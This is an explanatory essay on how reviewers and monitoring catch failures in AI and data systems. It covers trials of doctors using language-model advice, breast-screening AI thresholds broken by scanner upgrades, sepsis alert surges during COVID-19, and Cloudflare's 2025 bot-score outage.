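The third apartment experiment supports asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion, but clinical trials have been less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two orders of work among 70 American doctors who used a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they made their own diagnosis before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, although the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. A meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that looking at the case and the AI's output together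 worked better than judging first.

These results are better evidence of the value of good advice than of doctors' ability to catch bad advice. The AI alone averaged 87% in Everett and colleagues' trial, so moving towards its answers tended to raise doctors' scores. The researchers planted no errors in its advice. Even so, among doctors who judged each case before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted it and rose in 36%.

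The trial also suggested that a model may simply agree with a reviewer's answer after reading it. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent second opinion contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI went first.

Another approach is to plant test cases so that errors are less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including pairing up searchers and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer increased the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, which raises f in the formula. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (images known to contain a target) did not improve cancer detection over double screening, in which two people read each image.

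Explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the gains from the other two formats were not significant.

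Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses barely support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of the time when it came with almost none, and 63% to 80% of the time when it came in the ranked list. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the gain came from better advice. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong.

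The best evidence for a remedy comes from another randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

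The trial tested the benchmark score and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the effect. The traffic light seems more likely, since it rates each case and general warnings have failed elsewhere. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable. A panel of models can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts of the case, but it can't detect that the facts are wrong. After the payroll switch, all of the models would read the same 2.2 thousand.

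None of these trials varied how many cases a reviewer had to handle, so limits on workload remain mostly a proposal. Dratsch has suggested other measures to the Radiological Society of North America, such as showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions, but his experiment did not test them.

### When a person and a model do better together

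*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Two popular remedies, explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, made no significant difference.

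The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Both outcomes appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In telling apart bird species, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

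The experiments in that analysis date from before July 2023, and newer studies of language models in medicine are inconclusive. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible studies for *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In the two that used a combined score for diagnosis and treatment, adding a model raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

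*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, offers more favourable evidence. Most of the studies reported benefits, usually on short-term measures of a single task. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on research in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did best on written cases because people and AI systems make different mistakes.

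For faults in a data source, the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found matters more than the average. An upstream change can make a good model worse than its reviewer overnight, which in principle is when she can add the most. But she learned how far to trust the model during months when it was better than she was, and she has no reason to trust it less until she notices the change.

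## Hospital AI after a scanner upgrade and a change in patients

A reviewer who has learned to trust a good model needs some sign that it has got worse. In two hospital cases, the sign was a rise in the share of patients the model flagged. In Scotland, researchers reviewing old breast-screening images found that a software upgrade on the X-ray machines had roughly tripled the share flagged by a commercial AI. At the University of Michigan, nurses noticed within weeks of the first COVID-19 admission that a sepsis-prediction model was raising far too many alerts.

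### A threshold set on other machines

In British breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and a third settles disagreements. The service then calls some women back for further tests. The share it calls back is the recall rate, and the UK accepts rates below 9%.

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested how an AI would have done the same job. They ran Mia, a program from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening visits in the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. The women already had their results, so Mia did not affect their care. For each woman, Mia returned a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious images. It recommended recall for scores at or above a decision threshold, which the supplier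 had set at 0.1117 before the study.

At that threshold Mia would have recalled almost half of the women. The supplier then recalibrated the program by changing the threshold but not the model. The table compares the results on 45,444 visits that the supplier had not used for recalibration.

| Who decides | Women recalled | Recall rate | Cancers found, of the 303 that screening detected |
|---|---|---|---|
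| Mia, supplier's threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, after recalibration | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 |

In normal service, after both readers and any third opinion, 5.0% of all 55,916 visits led to a recall. Moving the threshold would have spared about 16,000 women a recall and missed 21 more cancers. The recalibrated program would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers the readers had missed and who were diagnosed before their next screening.

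Mia ranked the women well throughout, scoring a woman with cancer higher than a woman without it about 95% of the time. Like the KS statistic in credit scoring, this measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a supplier can truthfully report 95% for a program that would recall half the women screened.

The problem was a mismatch between Mia's scores and the cut-off. All five of Grampian's machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions models. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but had calibrated it on an older Hologic model and had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

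### A software upgrade that tripled the recall rate

At first the supplier chose a single new threshold, 0.2938, for all five machines. De Vries and colleagues then plotted the recall rate month by month, and on four machines it jumped at a particular date. Nobody had updated Mia during the study. From the headers of the image files, which record technical details, the researchers found that the jumps matched an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

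Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new software. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. The readers detected cancers about as well as before.

The upgrade dates help to rule out a change in the women. Technicians upgraded one machine in about September 2016 and three others between about February and May 2019, and the fifth kept its old software throughout. A change in the population would probably have raised the rate on all the machines at the same time, and the human readers would probably have recalled more women too. The upgrade changed how the machines recorded the same kinds of breasts, so it resembles the payroll company's switch from gross to net pay. The new version was meant as an improvement, and its several enhancements may have altered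 the images.

For more than two years, one machine ran the new software while the others ran the old. If Grampian had been using Mia with a single threshold, a woman's chance of recall would have depended heavily on which machine she was screened on.

The upgrade doesn't explain the original 48.3%, though. By the study's estimated dates, roughly four-fifths of the images in the comparison came from the old software. Even if Mia had recalled every woman scanned on the new software, it must also have recalled about a third of those scanned on the old. Most of the excess therefore came from using the supplier's threshold on a model of machine that nobody had checked it on.

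### Setting the threshold again

The supplier finally set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. With each, it aimed to make the share of cancers caught equal to the share of healthy women correctly not recalled. This is why the recall rate fell only to 13%, not to the normal service's 5%. On the comparison images, the two shares were 91.4% and 87.6%, so Mia would still have recalled about 12% of healthy women, who make up nearly all the women screened. A higher threshold would have brought the rate closer to 5% but missed more cancers.

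Recalibration needs cases whose outcomes are known, and these were scarce just after the upgrade. For the old software, the supplier counted a woman as healthy only if her next screening, three years later, was also clear. Too few women had reached that point on the new software, so the supplier counted anyone without a diagnosis as healthy. Cancer cases were also scarce, so the researchers provided 35 more from one machine to make the new threshold less sensitive to chance. De Vries and colleagues doubt that most screening centres have the data and technical staff to do this work themselves, and propose a national framework for setting thresholds.

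Google's system had a similar problem in England. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested it on old images from 115,973 women in five screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). It recalled 6.5% of the women, and the first reader recalled 5.5%. From November 2023 to February 2024, the team ran it live at 12 London sites belonging to two services, where it read images from 9,266 women in parallel with the normal process without influencing their care.

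After about two weeks, the team reviewed the recall rates. The AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for first readers. The team had aimed for an AI rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, so it raised both thresholds. For the rest of the run, first readers recalled 4.7% of women at both services. The AI recalled 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, and 10.0% at the second, which did not.

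The team had set the original thresholds on images from about 2016, and the services had since begun to use newer machines. In the older images, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on the Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those scanned on the Selenia Dimensions, the model that Grampian used. Kelly and colleagues also name other causes, including human readers who had come to recall fewer healthy women. As in Scotland, the AI still ranked cases well, and its ranking score was 0.98 in both the old images and the live run.

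If the recall rate rises because more women have cancer, raising the threshold on that evidence alone will cause the program to miss some of them. The team did not yet have outcomes, so it could not tell whether the program had become too sensitive or more of the women had cancer. Cancer was in fact more common in the period after the adjustment than before it.

### Why one reader cannot see the change

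The recall rates of Grampian's radiologists stayed steady after the upgrade, which suggests that the images looked ordinary to them. If they had worked with Mia's advice on the screen, a recommendation to recall a healthy woman would have looked like another of the false alarms that are routine in screening. Even with the recalibrated thresholds, fewer than 5 in every 100 women whom Mia would have recalled had cancer. A radiologist could have rejected every wrong recommendation without learning that the scanner's software had changed.

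The upgrade shows only in the rate, so someone has to count. How many cases that takes depends on the size of the rise. Let p₀ be the normal rate and p₁ the new one. A standard formula for the number of cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real rise four times in five.

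For a rise from 5% to 15%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.358 and 0.301. Their sum divided by 0.10 is 6.59, and the square of that is 43.4, so the test needs 44 cases. The formula is approximate for small numbers, and an exact calculation gives 52. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the sum is 0.558. Dividing it by 0.01 gives 55.8, so the test needs about 3,100 cases, which is about 70 times as many as the formula gives for the larger rise.

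Anyone who keeps a tally can therefore easily detect a tripled rate, and a busy clinic could do so within days. A one-point rise is much harder to detect. Neither London service had screened 3,100 women before the team changed the thresholds.

Detection also depends on whether cases from different machines are counted together. If one of five machines with equal workloads goes from a rate of 5% to 15% after an upgrade, the overall rate rises only to 7%, and detecting that takes about 820 cases. Counting each machine separately reveals the change after 44 cases from the upgraded machine, when the clinic has seen about 220 women. A radiologist who reads images from all five machines and, as at Grampian, shares the reading with ten colleagues would struggle to notice either pattern from memory.

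The formula also assumes that the normal rate is constant, but it varies. Between the two parts of the London run, the first readers' rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% at one service and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% at the other. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings in both the AI's results and the readers'. A shift of one percentage point in the AI's rate could easily come from a change in who came to the clinic. Even without these swings, a service that repeated the 5% test every week would get two or three false alarms a year by chance.

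Comparing the AI with human readers on the same women removes some of that noise. In Grampian, the AI's rate rose about threefold while the readers' stayed level, which a change in who attended could not easily explain. The comparison requires someone to read the images without seeing the AI's advice. The experiments with planted errors showed that readers readily move towards a suggestion on the screen, which would hide the gap between their rate and the AI's.

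Counting cancers would be a more direct check on whether the AI still finds them, but it is far slower. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring the AI's detection rate to within five percentage points for one group of women would take 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, but their whole live run included 73.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital sent staff an alert when an inpatient's score reached 6.

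In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. Piatek's university news article, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, quotes Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's committee on clinical AI, as recalling that the number of alerts "felt untenable" to the nurses. Having too many alerts is dangerous in itself, because staff who get alerts that need no action start to ignore them.

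Singh and colleagues then checked the nurses' impression against the data. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted alerts at the threshold of 6, with a maximum of one per patient per day.

| Weeks since the hospital's first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
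|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and patients who come in for these are usually less ill than others, so their absence explains some of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. The table's figures show that it could have raised the share to at most 14%. That is the share if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, so that the earlier 953 daily alerts were spread over the 6,634 remaining patients. The rest of the rise, about six points or 410 alerts a day, must have come from patients with higher scores than the hospitals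 had seen before.

Those alerts may have been right. More than a quarter of the patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so high scores for many of them were reasonable. In the journal letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), however, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now come from the new virus, and the temperature in the patient's record looked the same.

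If that explanation is right, the link between the inputs and the outcome had changed. The other explanation is that the hospital simply had sicker patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure how accurate the alerts were, so their data cannot show which is right. They point out that even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis for bacterial infection.

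At Michigan, the meaning of a fever had changed, but no data source had broken, so repairing a table or moving a threshold would not have solved the problem. The committee switched the alerts off, which spared nurses the false alerts but also stopped any correct ones. The study did not examine how patients fared during the pause.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on records from two German hospitals up to 2021. It found no such surge in alerts during the pandemic, and the models ranked patients as well as before. The sepsis and delirium models became miscalibrated, meaning that a predicted risk of 10%, for example, no longer matched how often the condition occurred, but the researchers found no loss in the models' usefulness for decisions.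 Most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the models, and they ran the models on old records without showing staff the alerts. The models had also been trained on each hospital's own patients, which may have helped.

### What became of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed weights for its inputs, while the second learns from the records of the hospital that uses it. A 2026 study led by Wong, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. Michigan, one of the four, had evidently turned alerts back on at some point, because all four used the first version for live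 alerts until they switched.

The new version was better everywhere. It scored a patient who went on to develop sepsis above one who did not 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. But the health systems needed different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases: 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each had already tuned the model to its own records. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, for much the same reason that Kheiron's threshold failed in Grampian.

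Local tuning does not protect a hospital from later changes, because the model learns from past records, which won't include the next pandemic or laboratory upgrade. The model's alerts may also affect the outcome data used to evaluate it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The case then counts as a correct prediction even though the alert helped to define it. The researchers acknowledge this risk, though they found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch.

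By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Would staff have noticed too few alerts?

Michigan's nurses noticed a change that made their work harder. If the pandemic had instead halved the number of alerts, their shifts would have been quieter and they might not have noticed. A single missed case is also hard to recognise at the bedside as a sign of a fault, because the new version misses 40% of sepsis cases at the thresholds above even when it works as intended.

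Evidence from an older kind of software suggests that faults can go unnoticed for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alerts were simple rules, not learned models, but they also used data from other systems.

One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still looked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients took their place. A researcher found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. By then, the rule had failed to issue an estimated 9,800 reminders.

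Another rule prompted lead tests for two-year-olds. An accidental edit added conditions that no child could meet, and the prompts stopped for 850 days. Engineers had to log every rule change, but they had made no entry for this rule since 2006. Wright's team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

By contrast, users reported the two faults that produced too many alerts almost immediately. After a software upgrade, the system issued 1.24 million alerts when about 380,000 were due, including a reminder to order a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes restarted and stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. The system then recommended one for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking it. The hospital needed several weeks to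 find the cause of this second fault.

In both the amiodarone and antiplatelet faults, a rule failed to recognise a drug that the patient was taking. This stopped alerts from the amiodarone rule, which fired when the drug was present, but produced too many from the antiplatelet rule, which fired when the drug was absent. A detail of a rule's logic can therefore determine whether an upstream fault causes too few alerts or too many, and whether staff find out in a day or in three years. Four cases from one hospital can't show how often this happens, but 27 of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey had seen at least one malfunction, and 18 had seen one linked to a change in data codes or fields.

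A breast-screening AI can also flag far fewer images from some machines than from others. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme through a commercial program that scores each one from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 23 for all machines, the AI flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and only 5.0% from Philips machines.

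A clinic with only the Philips machines would probably have been pleased, because 5% is close to a normal workload. But the AI had failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on those machines, compared with 4 of 82 on the Siemens and GE machines combined. Blum and colleagues then gave each manufacturer its own threshold, 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. The AI still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers, and even that result is probably optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds on the same images it used to test them. A threshold can correct scores that are uniformly too low, but it can't help when the AI ranks a cancer below many healthy images. The researchers suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, and they suggest that a programme might have to stop using it on such a machine.

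The programme and its radiologists had not known about the differences beforehand. A radiologist who reads images from all three manufacturers may learn that a score of 20 is nothing to worry about. That is dangerous with Philips images, because half of the cancers detected on them scored 28 or less.

Statistically, a fall is not much harder to detect than a rise. By the same formula, a drop from 15% to 5% takes about 60 cases to detect, compared with 44 for the rise from 5% to 15%. But a fall gives people less reason to look. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report models that seem to have changed, which works when the change adds to their workload. They also ask a hospital's AI committee to find out when new devices or data codes appear upstream of a model, and to check the model's outputs afterwards. In Boston, the gap in the lead-test prompts was immediately obvious once Wright's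 team graphed how often each of the system's 201 alerts had fired.

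## A database change that broke Cloudflare's bot detection in 2025

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, an American internet company, caused both an obvious failure, like the flood of alerts in Boston, and a hidden one. The newer version of the company's traffic software crashed, and websites around the world showed error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

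### How Cloudflare scores a web request

When someone opens a page on a website that uses Cloudflare, the request goes first to a Cloudflare data centre. Software there checks it for attacks and either returns a stored copy of the page or fetches the page from the website's own server. The program that handles each request is called the core proxy. Industry estimates quoted in International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) suggest that about 20% of all websites use Cloudflare.

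One part of the proxy, Bot Management, scores each request by how likely it is to come from a person rather than an automated program (a bot). Its machine-learning model uses inputs such as the technical details that a browser sends with each request. A score of 1 means that the request almost certainly came from a bot, and 99 that it almost certainly came from a person, according to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*. Customers use the score in their own rules. An online shop might block every request scoring below 30, the documentation's dividing line between likely bots and likely humans.

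In 2023, Cloudflare handled an average of 46 million requests per second, and its bot detection model gave the final score for more than 72% of them, far too many for people to check one at a time. People therefore oversee such a system almost entirely by noticing when something has changed.

The proxy reads a feature file that lists the inputs the model uses. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new copy to every machine in its network so that bot detection can keep up with attackers who change their methods. To save time, the proxy reserves memory for the inputs in advance, which requires a fixed maximum number of inputs. In November 2025 the maximum was 200, and the model used about 60.

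### From a permission to an oversized file

Most of what outsiders know about the fault comes from Cloudflare itself. Within a day, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, an account that the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer called unusually detailed. Prince (2025) explains that the feature file came from a database that runs on ClickHouse, a program that spreads large tables over many machines. Users query a table in a database named "default", and ClickHouse collects the rows from underlying tables in another named "r0".

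Users could already read the underlying tables indirectly. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making this access explicit to improve security and reliability. The change would let ClickHouse run every part of a query under the account of the user who sent it and apply that user's limits.

ClickHouse also keeps a catalogue of the columns in every table, and it shows users only the tables they have explicit access to. The program that built the feature file queried this catalogue for the name and type of every column in a table called "http_requests_features", without specifying a database. Before the change, the query returned columns only from the "default" database. Afterwards it also returned those from "r0", so each column appeared twice. The file doubled in size and exceeded the limit of 200 features.

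These numbers don't quite fit together, because twice 60 is only 120. Prince also writes that the change more than doubled the rows the query returned, and the file may have held more rows than the model used, but he does not reconcile the figures.

The limit existed to save memory, and it exposed the faulty file only because the file was so large. A doubled file of 180 rows would have passed. The effect on the model would then have depended on how the software matches values to inputs. If it matched them by position, the second slot would have held the value of input a instead of input b, and every later input would have been wrong too. The model would have produced nonsense scores without a crash to reveal the error.

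### Why the failure came and went

Engineers were applying the permissions change to one part of the database cluster at a time. The query ran every five minutes on some part of the cluster and produced a bad file only if that part already had the change. If a quarter of the cluster had the change, about a quarter of the files would be bad.

Making a change gradually normally limits the damage, since few users are exposed to a fault at first. Here it did not, because the next step in the pipeline quickly sent every file, good or bad, to the whole network. Customers everywhere had intermittent trouble until the whole cluster had the change. After that, every file was bad and the failure was constant.

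Prince writes that recovering and failing again was very unusual for an internal error, and the team suspected an attack. A botnet called Aisuru had recently been flooding targets with traffic. Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it ran on another company's machines. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), a Hacker News discussion, Prince said the company did not know why the page had failed but suspected a surge of visitors.

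| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers begin the permissions change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | The team investigates Workers KV, a storage service that seems to be the source |
| 13:05 | The team moves Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the errors |
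| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | The team stops new feature files and successfully tests an old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Prince's report gives the start as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. By the timeline, detection took three minutes and finding the trigger took more than two hours. People could easily see that something was wrong, but the failure first appeared in a storage service unrelated to bots, several steps away from the database. The repair then took almost another hour. On Hacker News, Prince explained that the team had no ready way to put a good file into the distribution queue and had to restart programs on a great many machines.

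### Error pages on one proxy, zeros on the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and both received the bad file. In FL2, the code that loaded the file counted too many inputs and returned an error. The programmer had called a function named "unwrap" on the result, declaring that an error could not happen, so the program stopped when one did. Visitors to sites on FL2 saw an error page.

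FL produced no errors, but it failed to calculate bot scores correctly and gave every request a zero. According to Cloudflare's documentation, zero means "not computed" and does not mean that a request is safe or human. But a rule that blocks scores below 30 also blocks zero, so the shop in the example would have turned away every visitor. Prince reports that customers with rules to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, while customers who did not use the score saw no effect. He does not say how many people were blocked.

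If the shop had instead blocked only scores from 1 to 29, zeros would have passed and every bot could have come in. Unlike the Allegheny software, Cloudflare's reserved zero for missing values, but a simple "less than" comparison treats zero as just another low score.

A shop on the old proxy would have had trouble diagnosing the problem, since a blocked person looks the same in its records as a blocked bot. Even if it worked out that its own rule was to blame, it might not have been able to switch the rule off. Cloudflare's login page depends on Turnstile, the company's test that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was also down, so only customers who had already logged in could use the control panel.

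At 13:05, the engineers worked around the problem by moving two services to the old proxy, because its missing bot scores did less damage than the new proxy's crashes.

If every customer had still been on the old proxy, the fault would not have caused a wave of error pages. Cloudflare did have a way to find a fault without them. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*, a February 2024 company post by Means, describes a system that compares the model's scores with requests whose origin is already known, partly because a separate pattern-matching program has identified them as bots. Unlike a lender, Cloudflare therefore gets some outcome data almost immediately. The system had already caught one silent failure, in which a software update wrongly marked people as bots. The model's accuracy fell on home internet connections, where most traffic is human, and engineers reversed the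 update before it reached most data centres.

In early 2024, however, Cloudflare was still only planning automatic alerts about the model's performance. Anyone watching a graph of scores on 18 November would have seen an obvious drop to zero on the old proxy.

### An assumption that nobody had written down

To predict the outage from the permissions change, an engineer would have needed to know that the catalogue would start listing "r0", that the program building the feature file read the catalogue, that its query named no database, and that the new proxy crashed when given more than 200 inputs. These facts concerned separate systems, probably with separate owners, and each looks harmless on its own.

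The query worked only because the catalogue had always returned columns from "default" alone. Nobody had written that condition into the query. A filter on the database name would have prevented changes in permissions from affecting the file, and anyone reading the code could have seen what its author expected.

Tests of the database would probably not have helped either. Users could still run their queries, and the catalogue had become more accurate, because it now listed tables that users could already read. The program that built the feature file was what Sculley and colleagues call an undeclared consumer of the catalogue. A useful test would have compared the results of the file-building query before and after the change, but only someone who knew about the query could have thought of it.

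Software can also rely on hidden assumptions about another company's data. *What came first* (Neuteboom, 2026) describes an update to 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's free service for looking up the internet addresses behind website names. On 8 January 2026, a change meant to save memory altered the order of the records in the service's answers. Most software ignores the order, but lookups failed in some programs that expected CNAME records, which mark one name as an alias of another, to come first. A written standard existed in this case, but it had been ambiguous about the order for 40 years.

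### Checking the file and keeping the old one

In his report of 18 November, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off everywhere, stop error reports from overloading its machines, and review how each part of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong.

The most direct remedy is to check the file as strictly as software checks files from strangers, which may be malformed. A check for duplicate names would have rejected the bad file before either proxy loaded it, whatever its size. Automatic checks can only test for conditions that somebody has thought of, though, and a file with the right number of distinct but wrong inputs would have passed.

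In its report on the completed repairs, Cloudflare (2026) explains what the proxy does after rejecting a file. It first keeps using the last good configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is none, it either lets traffic through with reduced functions ("fail open") or refuses it ("fail close"), depending on which does less harm. Bot Management lets traffic through in that case. If this arrangement had been in place on 18 November, the model would have kept running with a file a few minutes old, and hardly anyone would have noticed a difference.

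These fallbacks also make failures harder to notice. If the query had stayed broken for a month, the model would have run on a month-old list of inputs without producing an error page, so someone has to track the age of the file. Letting traffic through has a similar weakness if missing scores still arrive as zeros, because customers' rules would keep blocking people. In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare proposed giving such traffic an acceptable default classification, which would avoid this problem.

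Switches for turning features off would have helped less, because they could have shortened the outage only after 13:37, when the team knew which feature to turn off. They also carry their own risk. On the day of the outage, a Hacker News commenter warned that a bug in a global switch could disable an entire system instead of one feature.

Something close to this happened seventeen days later, on 5 December, when engineers used such a switch to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and the old proxy crashed when it tried to read data that the switch had removed. The outage affected about 28% of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes. This time the old proxy failed visibly and the new one was unaffected, so visible failures are not specific to newer software.

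### Releasing data files gradually

Several commenters noticed that Prince's list did not include gradual release, which Cloudflare already used for software. New versions went first to the company's own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could automatically reverse a release if it detected a problem. Configuration changes, including the feature file, skipped these stages because attackers move quickly. The switch on 5 December also skipped them. The company announced gradual release for configuration that day, and by May 2026 it had built Snapstone, a tool that applies gradual release and automatic rollback to any configuration file a team registers.

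Cloudflare expects that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure. This is easy to believe for the new proxy, because one percent of 46 million requests per second is 460,000 per second, so a crash would show up almost immediately.

The zero scores on the old proxy would have been harder for automatic rollback to detect. Rollback responds to the measures each team chooses as signs of success or failure. If the Bot Management team had chosen only the rate of error pages, the faulty file would have passed every stage on the old proxy. Measuring the share of requests with a score of zero would have caught it. Cloudflare's 2026 report does not list the measures for this file.

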